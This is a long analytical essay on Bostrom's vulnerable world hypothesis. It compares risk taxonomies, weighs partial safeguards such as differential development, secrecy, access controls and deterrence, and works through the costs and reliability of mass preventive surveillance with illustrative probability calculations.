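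A risk that comes from real carelessness may not fit any of the types. Suppose two million hobbyists can alter a dangerous organism at home, and the work is safe for anyone who takes a simple precaution. One in 10,000 ignores it, and each of these 200 people has a 1 per cent chance per year of releasing something that kills billions. The chance of at least one release in a year is about 87 per cent, which is plainly a vulnerability. But it is not type-0, because responsible people would all have taken the precaution, and it is not type-1 if type-1 requires bad intentions. If most hobbyists skipped the precaution to save time, convenience would be the sort of ordinary incentive that type-2a requires, but here only one in 10,000 skips it.

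The simplest solution would be to broaden type-1 so that the apocalyptic residual includes extremely reckless people. Bostrom's wording nearly allows this, since he defines the residual as actors who "would act in ways that destroy civilization", without saying that they must intend to. Sotos's model of how long civilizations survive already counts incompetence along with malice.

However, Bostrom does seem to have intentions in mind, because his note on type-0 as the limiting case of type-1 counts only ill-intentioned actors. The careless hobbyists are not ill-intentioned, but they are not a type-0 case either, since they are not "normally responsible". Treating type-0 as a limiting case can also make the two types seem more alike than they are. If nobody had bad intentions, a type-1 technology would do no harm, but a type-0 technology would be just as dangerous.

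Sorting AI risks into "accident" and "misuse" raises a similar problem. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that analysts have described both kinds of harm well, but that some risks, such as AI's effects on the stability of nuclear deterrence, do not fit neatly into either. They add a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's incentives, for example by making competition seem winner-take-all. Risks that arise this way are close to Bostrom's type-2 vulnerabilities.

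The word "accident" remains ambiguous even with this addition. One commenter on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, replies that people do blame a company for an accident with its product, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. So a reader who hears that a disaster would be an accident still does not know whether more care would have prevented it, which is what separates type-0 from negligence.

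### Origin, scaling and endgame

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, do have a category for negligence. They classify a human-made risk by whether it takes few or many people to set it off, and whether those people foresee or intend the harm. They put the boundary between few and many at around a hundred thousand or a million people. The last column of this table gives the nearest of Bostrom's types, though the matches are rough.

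| Origin | People needed | What they know or want | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | Few | Do not foresee the harm | Type-0 |
| Accident | Few | Foresee that it could happen, but do not intend it | Type-2a if incentives drive them, otherwise none |
| Malicious | Few | Intend the harm | Type-1 |
| Latent | Many | Do not know about the harm | Type-0 |
| Commons | Many | Know, but carry on | Type-2b |
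| Conflict | Many | Intend the harm, usually as a means to something else | Type-2a |

Their examples of accidents include an engineered pathogen escaping despite safety precautions and a nuclear war starting because of a technical fault. The latent category is also useful because Bostrom's main examples of type-0 involve a single experiment, whereas many people can share the same ignorance. For example, people used asbestos widely before they learned that it damaged their health.

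Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, however, pay less attention than Bostrom does to whether a motive is normal. If a frightened president orders a surprise attack with the help of a few officers, the table would group the attack with terrorism, because it is intentional and takes few people. Bostrom groups it with the arms race that frightened the president, which seems more informative.

Their scheme also follows a risk after it has begun. In the scaling phase, a catastrophe may be global from the start, grow in one or two big steps (which they call leverage), or spread in many small ones, like an epidemic. In the endgame, they ask how it could reach everyone or make long-term survival impossible. If c is the chance that a catastrophe begins, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction, the probability of extinction is

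p = c × g × e.

For example, if c is 10 per cent, g is 20 per cent and e is 1 per cent, the chance of extinction is 0.02 per cent. The chance of a global catastrophe is c × g, or 2 per cent, which is a hundred times higher. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is well short of extinction, so the endgame matters much less to him, but scaling still matters a great deal. His types mostly describe how a disaster begins. They do not distinguish a type-1 weapon that does all its damage at once from one that spreads for months, during which people could still respond.

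The easy nukes scenario, however, is hard to fit into Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' classification because it consists of hundreds of separate attacks, none of which grows into a global catastrophe.

### When complexity is the danger

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, complain that research on existential risk concentrates on sudden events that could kill everyone directly. They think slower and less direct paths to the same outcome may be more likely. They express the risk as

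existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

A hazard is an external source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, and exposure is the contact between the two. Weaknesses can come from human nature, people's place in the universe, failure to act, bad actions, or deliberate design. In these terms, a black ball is mainly a hazard, and the semi-anarchic default condition is the weakness that makes it fatal. Liu and colleagues would add many other weaknesses, such as public distrust of the authorities, which may do little harm until something else goes wrong.

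Their approach makes it easier to see how one technology can affect several risks. They give the example of AI-enhanced surveillance, which could help stop someone from engineering a pandemic, reducing what Bostrom calls a type-1 danger. It could also help a totalitarian regime find its opponents. If it revealed the location of hidden nuclear weapons, it would increase a type-2a danger.

Manheim (2020), in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, proposes a fifth possibility in addition to Bostrom's four types. Even if the urn contains no black ball, the white and gray ones may pile up until civilization is so complex and interdependent that it collapses. If a system needs all of its N parts, and each part fails independently with probability F₁, F₂ and so on, the chance that the system fails is

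1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N).

Manheim compares an old family farm, which depended on the family, a blacksmith and draft animals, with a modern one that depends on satellites, computer chips and remote servers. If each input has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, a farm with three essential inputs has about a 3 per cent chance of failing, and one with 60 has about a 45 per cent chance. Real farms can often replace a missing input, so 45 per cent is too pessimistic, but Manheim argues that backups and old skills tend to disappear as systems become more efficient.

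All of civilization would collapse only if three further conditions held. People would have to be unable to go back to simpler systems. Failures would have to be so rare that systems became far too complex to repair or replace before a failure happened. And failures would have to spread from system to system or have a common cause. The second condition means that moderate spending on reliability could make things worse, by preventing some of the small failures that would warn people about a large one.

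Hidden dependence of this kind does exist. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory. But a shortage of car paint is far less serious than the collapse of civilization, and Manheim acknowledges that modern computer networks are not fragile, because engineers designed them to cope with failures. His evidence shows that fragility can go unnoticed, but not that it will keep growing until collapse is almost certain.

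It is also doubtful that this is a fifth type. Manheim argues that firms spend too little on resilience because a firm can lose no more than its own existence, while its failure may harm everyone who depends on it. He compares this with Bostrom's climate example. If many firms each save money by removing their backups, and the combined effect is collapse, this is a type-2b vulnerability. The definition of type-2b refers to a "level of technology", not to one particular invention, so it can apply without a black ball. If the fragility is so well hidden that even careful and cooperative people would build the same systems, it is more like type-0, though that definition refers to a particular technology.

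Bostrom set out to classify only technological vulnerabilities, which is a good reason for leaving out asteroids. It is a weaker reason for leaving out bad institutions, since he counts institutional designs and ideologies as technologies. It does not exclude a volcanic eruption that destroys a complex civilization but would not have destroyed a simpler one, because the trigger is natural but the weakness is technological. Nor does it justify leaving out the careless hobbyists, whose organism is as much a product of technology as a terrorist's.

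## How far do measures short of surveillance and global governance go?

Bostrom lists four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that the world no longer contains a large population with the usual human range of them.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

Bostrom thinks the first two hold only limited promise, and he thinks the same of several narrower measures, such as keeping dangerous information secret. All of these are less drastic than watching everyone or creating a world authority, so it matters how much protection they would give.

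### Stopping or steering technology

A permanent halt to new technology would prevent every future black ball, whatever its type. But Bostrom defines technology broadly, so people everywhere would have to stop inventing almost anything. He considers this unrealistic, and he thinks that if it succeeded, the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. A halt would also leave existing nuclear weapons in place.

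Giving up a few especially dangerous lines of research is more practical. For example, Bostrom would discourage work on laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium. Any enrichment method that needs less energy or a smaller plant weakens one of the main barriers to the spread of nuclear weapons, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that.

More generally, he recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can help even if people will eventually invent everything that is possible, because the order of inventions still matters. Suppose that a weapon will arrive in 2030 and a complete defence against it in 2040, and that the chance of devastation is 10 per cent in each year between. Civilization then has a

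0.9^10 ≈ 35%

chance of surviving the gap. If researchers delayed the weapon by three years and completed the defence three years sooner, the gap would be four years and the chance of survival would be 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent.

Scientists sometimes justify dangerous work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. Bostrom replies that if their work didn't affect when the discovery happened, it would be a waste of time and money, and that a difference of even a month could be important. If devastation would kill 1.2 billion people and has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, one extra month without a defence adds a risk of almost 1 per cent, or about ten million expected deaths.

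The hard part is knowing which technologies are protective. Bostrom considers some cases fairly obvious. He would promote better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better ways to detect secret weapons programmes, and he would think twice before speeding up the development of DNA synthesis machines. Other cases depend on the type of vulnerability. A shield that could stop a few nuclear missiles would help against a fanatic who had obtained one. Between two nuclear powers, the same shield might make a first strike safe for the attacker, who would only have to stop the few missiles that survived. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, mention that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences that might undermine deterrence. In a type-2a case like this, the protective technologies are those that keep each side's retaliatory weapons safe, such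 as quieter submarines.

In a type-2b case, a cheap substitute for the harmful activity may be the best protection. If clean energy cost less than coal, people would have no selfish reason to burn coal. Differential development gives much less guidance about type-0 vulnerabilities, because nobody knows which technology is dangerous.

### Who would pay for protection?

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a similar proposal, which he called d/acc, in a November 2023 essay. He wants to speed up technologies that make people safer without putting a central authority in charge. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, quotes him as saying that d/acc stands for defensive acceleration, or perhaps for decentralized or differential acceleration.

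This emphasis on decentralization can conflict with Bostrom's advice. For instance, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a synthesis machine. This might protect people well, but it would centralize DNA synthesis.

Nielsen thinks the two proposals overlap considerably and leave the same problem unsolved. Protection is close to a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they pay for it, so markets supply too little of it. Suppose an office air filter costs $1,000 a year. It saves the owner $600 by keeping staff healthy, and saves other people $900 because the staff infect fewer of them. The filter is worth $1,500 in all, but an owner who buys it loses $400. A subsidy of slightly more than $400 would make the filter worth buying for the owner.

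A tax could discourage dangerous technologies in the same way. Nielsen suggests that governments might put a Pigouvian tax, which is a tax on harm to others, on AI companies, much like a carbon tax. He notes that future harms would be harder to deal with than immediate ones. Suppose a company's product adds a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing 1.2 billion people. That is 1,200 expected deaths a year, so at a million dollars per life, the tax should be 1.2 billion dollars. If the true risk is one in a billion, the tax should be only 1.2 million. Nobody could settle a dispute over the risk by waiting to see what happened, because a disaster might leave no company to pay or court to enforce payment.

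Nielsen is also uneasy that almost every proposal of this kind uses more technology to address the dangers of technology. Each one shifts power from everyone else to people who can design and build things.

### Can defence keep up with attack?

Buterin's idea soon attracted support. Matt Clifford, who co-led the first AI Safety Summit, called defensive acceleration "one of the most important ideas in the world today". According to the careers organization 80,000 Hours, the start-up incubator he co-founded then launched a programme inspired by Buterin's essay. Buterin (2025) restated the case in a follow-up essay, translated as *Vitalik's new article*. According to a summary by ChainCatcher, another cryptocurrency news site, the worst periods in history often come when attackers have a large advantage over defenders, for example when it is easier to create a virus than to develop a vaccine.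 If so, making defence easier would remove the cause of the danger without anyone having to control the attackers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), by contrast, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that defence cannot be relied on in this way. They expect AI to produce a century's worth of new technology, including new weapons, in under a decade. They point out that a swarm of drones currently costs much less to build and operate than to defend against, and that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. They also warn that a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill most people unless there had been "very substantial defensive preparations", such as stockpiles of protective suits.

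Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are pessimistic for a more general reason. If dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists, defence has to succeed against every weapon of mass destruction, which they consider a very strong requirement. If five such weapons appear, and there is an independent 80 per cent chance of being able to defend against each, the chance of being able to defend against all five is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent.

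These are good arguments against relying on defence alone, but they don't show that defence is useless. Barnett and Scher accept that it may avoid some risks. The warning about pathogens is conditional, and it implies that suits and other preparations could save many people if governments paid for them beforehand. Nobody knows whether attackers will keep their advantage. Bostrom thinks that some kinds of destruction might stay easier to cause than to protect against, even at technological maturity, when people can do nearly everything that is physically possible. For such a vulnerability, differential development could only delay the danger.

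### Changing what people want

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. His estimate is low because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. It might be one, a thousand or a million, and he suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely.

Suppose that the residual contains a million people who are able to use the technology, and that the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization lies somewhere between one and a million, spread evenly on a log scale. This range covers six orders of magnitude. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number needed is between 500,000 and a million, which is

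log₁₀(1,000,000) − log₁₀(500,000) = 0.30

of an order of magnitude. The risk therefore falls by 0.30/6, or 5 per cent. If the residual is only 1,000 people at the start, the range covers three orders of magnitude, and the risk falls by 0.30/3, or 10 per cent. To halve the risk in the first case, the residual would have to shrink from a million people to a thousand.

The higher figure fits Bostrom's examples. He imagines technologies that would let an average person kill one million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Causing 1.2 billion deaths would take 1,200 attackers with the weakest of these technologies and one with the strongest, a range of about three orders of magnitude.

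This reasoning leaves out time, however. In the earlier example of 10,000 groups, any one of which could devastate civilization, the chance of surviving a two-year wait for a defence was about 14 per cent. With half as many groups, it would be 37 per cent, so halving the residual would be very valuable. If the defence took ten years, halving the residual would hardly matter, because the chance of survival would be below 1 per cent either way.

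Ćirković argues similarly for studying the residual and trying to shrink it. He argues that deradicalization would help to gain time even if some dangerous people remained. Because he thinks totalitarianism creates many of these people, he would concentrate on limiting totalitarian movements and helping those they have radicalized. He suspects that people who turned against the world because they hated a totalitarian regime may be easier to deradicalize, since their hatred suggests they still have a moral sense.

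This is worth trying, but finding the right people would be difficult. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, a programme that cannot identify them has to reach a million people for each one it is meant to help. Ćirković also warns that heavy surveillance could make the residual larger by creating a regime that radicalizes people.

Changing motives is more promising for type-2a vulnerabilities, because there may be only a handful of governments to change. Bostrom says that the safe-first-strike scenario would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. This could work even in the earlier example of profitable conquest, where attacking scored +5 against a neighbour that waited and −60 against one that attacked, while waiting to be attacked scored −100. Suppose that a government dislikes killing its neighbours enough to count any attack as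 a further loss of 20 points. If q is the chance that the neighbour will attack, attacking has an expected value of

−15 × (1 − q) − 80q = −15 − 65q,

which is better than the −100q from waiting only if q is above about 43 per cent. Two governments like this could live in peace as long as each roughly trusted the other. But if only one of them had changed, the other would still attack.

In a type-2b case, a large part of the world's population would have to change. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their income, but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He guesses that saving less than 1 per cent of income might be enough to tempt half of all people, which would be consistent with how little most people give to global charities. He concedes that people might give up more to avoid doing harm than to do good.

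Suppose everyone earns 14,000 dollars a year and the threshold is 1 per cent of income, or 140 dollars. More than half will then refuse to do the harmful thing for 100 dollars, but more than half will do it for 200. If people became altruistic enough to double the threshold to 280 dollars, most would refuse 200 dollars, but most would still accept 300. So this enormous moral improvement would prevent devastation only when the action was worth between 140 and 280 dollars a year. The indirect effect might be larger. Bostrom notes that slightly kinder people might be more willing to support stronger governance. For example, someone who would not give up 300 dollars alone might well vote for a law that made everyone do so.

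Better motives would not prevent a type-0 disaster, because the people who cause it already mean well.

### Keeping secrets

Secrecy mainly addresses type-1 vulnerabilities, since it limits how many people know how to cause destruction. Bostrom considers it a stopgap at best, because scientists can rediscover what others have hidden.

Bostrom cites several historical attempts to restrict information, and most are discouraging. Szilard persuaded some physicists not to publish work on nuclear fission, but others refused, some because they thought openness was sacred in science. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but in the late 1970s the magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the government. American agencies also failed to stop the publication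 and use of strong encryption. When scientists debated whether to publish certain research on bird flu, the controversy may have drawn more attention to the results than publication would have. Bostrom acknowledges that this record may be misleading, because the public would never hear about a secret that scientists had kept successfully.

Secrecy helps less in a type-2a case, because powerful states have scientists and spies of their own. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Spies helped, but Bostrom says the Soviet project would have taken only another year or two without them. In a type-2b case, a process has to be in wide use to do much damage, so it can hardly be secret. Secrecy could also make a type-0 disaster more likely, because fewer people would be able to notice the mistake.

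### Controlling materials and equipment

Access controls work best when a weapon needs something rare, such as plutonium. They would be almost useless in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, where the ingredients are widely available.

Controls also help while only specialists can handle a new technology, because careful screening of applicants to their laboratories might keep it out of the wrong hands for a few years. In the United States, institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must already assess the suitability of staff with access to them, and federal agencies vet the same people. Bostrom sees two weaknesses in this system. A malicious person can look for a country with laxer rules, and the rules focus on samples of organisms, although information and technology are increasingly the main worry.

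DNA synthesis shows why the second weakness matters. Companies make DNA to order, so a customer may be able to obtain genetic material without access to a guarded sample. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. In May 2025 an executive order required officials to revise or replace it. A condition on federal funding does not bind customers who do without that funding, or suppliers willing to serve them.

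Gaps like these matter more than their size suggests. If 19 out of 20 suppliers screen their orders, 95 per cent of ordinary customers may be checked, but a determined attacker will look for the supplier that doesn't screen. Bostrom therefore favours stricter rules on identifying customers across the biotechnology supply industry, and questions whether amateur genetic engineering, such as making plants that glow in the dark, is worth the risk of spreading such abilities. Barnett and Scher also consider DNA synthesis a good target for controls, because monitoring it could reduce some biological risks at small cost.

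Access controls can help against type-2a vulnerabilities by limiting the number of powerful actors. Bostrom partly credits treaties and nonproliferation efforts with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. But access controls do not make those nine states less likely to use their weapons.

### Threatening punishment

Punishment deters people who care what happens to them. Suppose that 8,000 people would each destroy a city if they were sure of getting away with it, and that certain capture would deter 90% of them. That would save many cities, but the remaining 800 attackers would be enough to devastate civilization, according to the earlier calculation for easy nukes. People in the apocalyptic residual are by definition willing to act even when they would suffer greatly for it, so harsher sentences would not stop them. Barnett and Scher make the same point about suicide terrorists.

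Deterrence is much more useful between states, because an ordinary government wants to survive, so a secure second strike can keep the peace in a situation that would otherwise be a type-2a vulnerability. In a type-2b case, fines can work very well if governments are willing to impose them, since people who pollute to save money will stop when polluting costs more. Nobody can deter a type-0 disaster, because the people responsible don't think they are doing anything wrong.

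### Caution and risk assessment

Extra caution is the natural response to a type-0 vulnerability. Everyone involved would stop if they knew of the danger, so a scientist who discovers it in time can prevent the disaster by telling the others. But Bostrom adds that caution helps only if the first careful actor is not followed by a rush of less careful ones. If one laboratory postpones an experiment for ten years of safety research and another performs it the following year, the first has delayed the disaster by only a year. The careful laboratory therefore has to find convincing evidence quickly, or persuade the others to wait while it looks.

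Caution helps much less against the other types. In a type-1 case, the people who need to hold back are the ones who want to do harm. In a type-2b case, one person's restraint makes no noticeable difference. In a type-2a race, a careful government or company may even increase the danger by letting a reckless competitor take the lead. Bostrom also doubts that urging people to be careful will work when they get profit or prestige from taking a risk that falls mostly on others.

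Risk assessment reduces risk only if somebody acts on the result. It can also increase risk, because a report on how a technology might cause a disaster could help someone who wants to cause one.

### Could anyone map the dangers in advance?

Ćirković proposes risk assessment on a much larger scale. He wants researchers to map possible technologies, showing which inventions lead to which others, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. People could then find the black balls in the urn and leave them there. He criticizes Bostrom for treating invention as almost random and concentrating on controlling its results, and thinks it would make more sense to direct the process itself.

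Researchers have already mapped some individual technologies, using expert surveys, patent analysis and computer simulations. Ćirković describes methods from the aerospace industry that combine such techniques and allow for imprecise or conflicting evidence. He would also draw on exploratory engineering, the study of what future engineers could build given known physics.

He compares the task to repairing a car. Finding one faulty part among tens of thousands looks hopeless to most drivers, but a good mechanic knows roughly what each group of parts does and which parts tend to fail. He offers this as a reply to Bostrom's remark that giving up technology looks "exceedingly unpromising", but Bostrom was talking about giving up technology in general and agrees that people should avoid particular dangerous directions. The comparison is also limited, because mechanics know which parts fail from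 seeing many broken cars, and nobody has seen an invention destroy a civilization.

Ćirković responds to the objection that the map would be too complex with a list of things that people famously and wrongly called impossible. Orville Wright, for example, said that no aeroplane would ever fly from New York to Paris. These mistakes show that the map might be possible, but they also show that experts predict technology badly, which is a reason to expect errors in the map.

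A successful map would also be dangerous because it would show malicious people where to look. Even a vague hint can lead people to a dangerous technology. Ćirković mentions that H. G. Wells predicted nuclear warfare in a 1914 novel, which helped inspire Szilard's idea of the chain reaction. Nielsen compares such technologies to demons in folk tales, which people can summon by saying their true names. He thinks early warnings about AI inspired several people who wanted power to found what are now leading AI companies. A map would therefore be safest if it marked broad areas that need protection, such as airborne disease, and left out how an attack might work.

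### Do partial measures add up?

People who favour one of these measures often want others too. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025) reports that Buterin also wants legal liability for those who develop, deploy and use AI, and a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent in a "soft pause". Barnett and Scher think strict controls on the supply of dangerous technology would make a defensive strategy more workable.

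Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. In biotechnology, he suggests tracking important equipment, checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening the treaty against biological weapons. He also wants funding bodies to ask whether a project's results would help terrorists. But he warns that such measures cover only some scenarios and may work only for a time. He mostly examines whether secrecy, access controls, deterrence and caution would each be a general solution on its own, so he leaves open how much they could do together.

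They could do a great deal if a defence is on its way. Take the 10,000 groups again, which together carry out an average of one successful attack per year. If a complete defence is two years away, the expected number of attacks before it arrives is two. Now suppose that secrecy halves the number of groups that know what to do, that access controls make half of all attempts fail, and that deradicalization halves the number of groups willing to try. Suppose also that faster research halves the wait. The expected number of attacks falls to

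2 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.125,

and the chance of survival rises from 14 per cent to e^(−0.125), or about 88 per cent. Any one of the four measures alone would raise it only to 37 per cent.

The benefit is smaller when many attacks are necessary and nobody knows how many. Together, the first three measures would cut the number of successful attackers to an eighth, reducing 800 destroyed cities to 100 and 1.2 billion deaths to 150 million. This would still be an appalling disaster, but well below the threshold for civilizational devastation. If there had been 8,000 attackers at the start, though, the remaining 1,000 would still kill 1.5 billion people. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, as Bostrom assumes, three halvings reduce the risk by 15 to 30 per cent, three times as much as one halving.

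The measures may also fail together. A wealthy group with its own scientists could work out the secret, make its own materials and keep its members loyal, so the first three measures might all do little to stop it. Multiplying their separate effects would then greatly overstate their combined effect.

Even measures this effective are not enough if no defence ever arrives. With the first three in place, the 10,000 groups would still carry out one successful attack every eight years on average. Civilization would have about a 29 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 2 per cent chance of lasting thirty.

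## Against which types does surveillance help?

Secrecy, access controls and deradicalization won't stop everyone from attempting an attack, and in a type-1 case a few attackers may be enough to devastate civilization. Bostrom's more general answer is preventive policing, in which a state watches people closely enough to stop a forbidden act before it happens.

### Why type-1 calls for interception

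Ordinary policing works mostly by catching offenders after the crime and deterring others. The threat of punishment does not deter the apocalyptic residual, and an arrest made after a city has been destroyed comes too late to save its people. An attack that kills billions may also leave no police to make the arrest.

Bostrom imagines that somebody discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction, the method becomes widely known, and the materials are everywhere. Secrecy and access controls have then failed, so the remaining option is to catch people while they are preparing an attack. He warns that a society that suddenly finds itself in this position may be too late to save itself.

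### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive surveillance could look like. The original panopticon was the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate.

In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones facing several directions, which continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI software works out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If the activity looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex that operates day and night. A "freedom officer" there watches and listens, and can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People who keep ignoring warnings may face arrest.

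Wearers may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Both software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. Encryption does not prevent monitoring, because the cameras capture what people type and what is on their screens. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of the full range of ways people could use such a system.

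### What would it cost?

Bostrom says that if the price fell to around 140 dollars per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 8.2 billion people the bill would be

8.2 billion × $140 ≈ $1.15 trillion,

which is less than 1 per cent only if world GDP is above about 115 trillion dollars. At market exchange rates it is now close to that figure, so the claim is roughly right but has little to spare. When the article appeared in 2019, there were about 7.7 billion people and world GDP was about 88 trillion dollars, so the system would have cost about 1.2 per cent.

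The claim holds by a wider margin at purchasing-power parity, a measure that allows for lower prices in poorer countries. World GDP on this measure was roughly 135 trillion dollars in 2019 and is roughly 200 trillion now, so the cost comes to about 0.8 per cent of the 2019 figure and 0.6 per cent of today's. Market rates are better for estimating the cost of cameras and chips, which countries buy at world prices, while purchasing-power parity is better for the wages of local officers.

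The burden would also fall more heavily on poor countries. A cost of 140 dollars per person is 0.2 per cent of income where the average income is 70,000 dollars, but 20 per cent where it is 700 dollars. Rich countries would presumably have to pay for much of the system in poor ones.

The 140-dollar figure is a supposition about how far prices might fall, not an estimate, and the total cost depends heavily on how often the software alerts an officer. Suppose an officer takes five minutes to handle an alert and works 1,800 hours a year. About 380,000 officers could handle one alert per tag per year, but one per tag per day would require about 139 million. At the world's average income of about 14,000 dollars a year, their pay alone would come to 1.9 trillion dollars a year, well over the whole budget.

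Bostrom thinks the system would plausibly save money overall at 140 dollars, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. But this saving depends on using the tags against ordinary crime, a much wider purpose than preventing mass destruction.

### How reliable would it have to be?

As an illustration, suppose everyone can use a type-1 technology and one person in a million is willing to. With 8.2 billion people, there would be 8,200 attackers, about ten times as many as in the earlier calculation for easy nukes, where only a tenth of the world's population could make a bomb.

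If each attacker would destroy one city and kill 1.5 million people, the police would have to stop about 90 per cent of them just to keep the death toll below the threshold for civilizational devastation. If the world could bear 100 successful attacks, they would have to stop

8,100 / 8,200 ≈ 98.8%.

The standard is far higher if one success is fatal, as in "moderately easy bio-doom". Let m be the chance that the system misses any particular attacker. The chance that it misses none of them is

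(1 − m)^8,200.

To have a 95 per cent chance of stopping all 8,200 attackers, a surveillance system must stop about 99.9994 per cent of them, missing only about one in 160,000. Even then, if 8,200 new attackers appeared every year, the chance of getting through 14 years without a successful attack would be slightly less than half.

Secrecy, access controls and deradicalization would make the task easier. In the earlier example, they together cut the number of successful attackers to an eighth. If they did the same here, the police would face 1,025 attackers and could miss up to one in 20,000.

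These calculations assume that the system misses each attacker independently, but real failures would often be correlated. A software flaw, for example, might hide everyone who used the same trick. For the same average number of missed attackers, a system with correlated failures would have more years with no successful attack than one with independent failures, but in a bad year it might let thousands of attackers through.

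### False alarms

A state could stop every attacker by locking up the entire population, so it also matters how many innocent people the system suspects. Suppose that a test identifies all 8,200 attackers but wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. It then flags

8.2 billion × 1/1,000 = 8.2 million

innocent people, or 1,000 for each attacker. The test is right about 99.9 per cent of innocent people, yet someone it flags has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being an attacker, because attackers are so rare.

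Bostrom expects that once bombs had ruined a few great cities in the easy nukes scenario, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter if this would prevent another attack. With 8,200 plotters, that would mean jailing 820,000 innocent people. To keep to that ratio, a test for plotters could wrongly flag only one person in 10,000. A random prisoner would then have about a 1 per cent chance of being a plotter. Bostrom uses the same figure in another example, in which a state locks up anyone who seems more than 1 per cent likely to try to destroy a city.

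In the High-tech Panopticon, however, an alert normally leads to further review rather than prison. Bostrom suggests in a note that the software could send an anonymized clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities would receive the full version if at least 10 of them voted to investigate further.

Suppose each viewer votes to investigate 5 per cent of innocent clips but only 20 per cent of clips that show real plots. If viewers judge independently, about 2.8 per cent of innocent clips get ten votes or more, as do 99.8 per cent of clips that show real plots. This cuts the number of innocent suspects from 8.2 million to about 230,000, or 28 for each attacker, and misses only about 19 attackers. So many viewers together could be useful even if each is quite bad at spotting plots. But a plotter who made his work look like cooking might fool nearly all of them. Missing 19 attackers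 would be bearable if each could destroy only one city, but fatal if any one of them could kill billions.

The number of false alarms also depends on how often the test runs. If it wrongly flags one person in 1,000 every day, it produces about three billion false alarms a year, and an innocent person has a 31 per cent chance of being flagged at least once in that year.

A narrower system would fit tags only to people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern". At the same price per person, tagging 8.2 million people would cost about 1.15 billion dollars a year, a thousandth of the full system's cost. But if the list included only 90 per cent of the attackers, the other 820 would go unwatched. If each of them killed 1.5 million people, 1.23 billion people would die, which is the threshold for devastation. Bostrom also mentions a milder policy of keeping people under weak suspicion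 away from the necessary equipment and materials, though this would have the same limits as other access controls.

### Three conditions for interception

According to Bostrom, whether police can intercept an attack depends on how long it takes to use the technology destructively, how observable the preparations are, and whether anyone can tell them apart from behaviour that society does not want to prohibit.

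Time makes an enormous difference. Suppose that each day of preparation carries a 5 per cent chance of attracting the attention of the police. Someone who needs a week has a

0.95^7 ≈ 70%

chance of finishing undetected. Someone who needs a year has less than one chance in 100 million. At this rate, even the standard of 99.9994 per cent is within reach for any weapon that takes about eight months to make. A bomb that someone can make in an afternoon would require nearly perfect detection within hours, and officers close enough to arrive before he had finished.

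The calculation assumes that each day brings an independent chance of discovery, but someone whose work looks innocent one day will probably look innocent the next. A long project is therefore much easier to stop only if some part of it looks unusual.

The freedom tag would help most with the second condition, visibility. A camera around a person's neck shows what he is doing at the kitchen table, which a phone company's records do not. If he hid the tag in a drawer, the loss of a useful picture could set off an alert. But if one tag in 1,000 broke on a given day, 8.2 million people would need checking, and a few of them might have broken their tags on purpose.

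The third condition may be the hardest to meet, because a camera can record an act without revealing its purpose. In the easy nukes scenario, almost everyone handles glass, metal and batteries, so police could only look for the arrangement that makes a bomb. A biologist growing a dangerous microbe for a vaccine may do exactly what an attacker does until the moment of release. Detection would be even harder in the earlier scenario of a million hospital staff who write genetic programs for individual patients, because a treatment and a weapon might visibly differ only in part of a long genetic sequence. To recognize the weapon, the monitoring software would need to understand biology at least as well as the attacker did.

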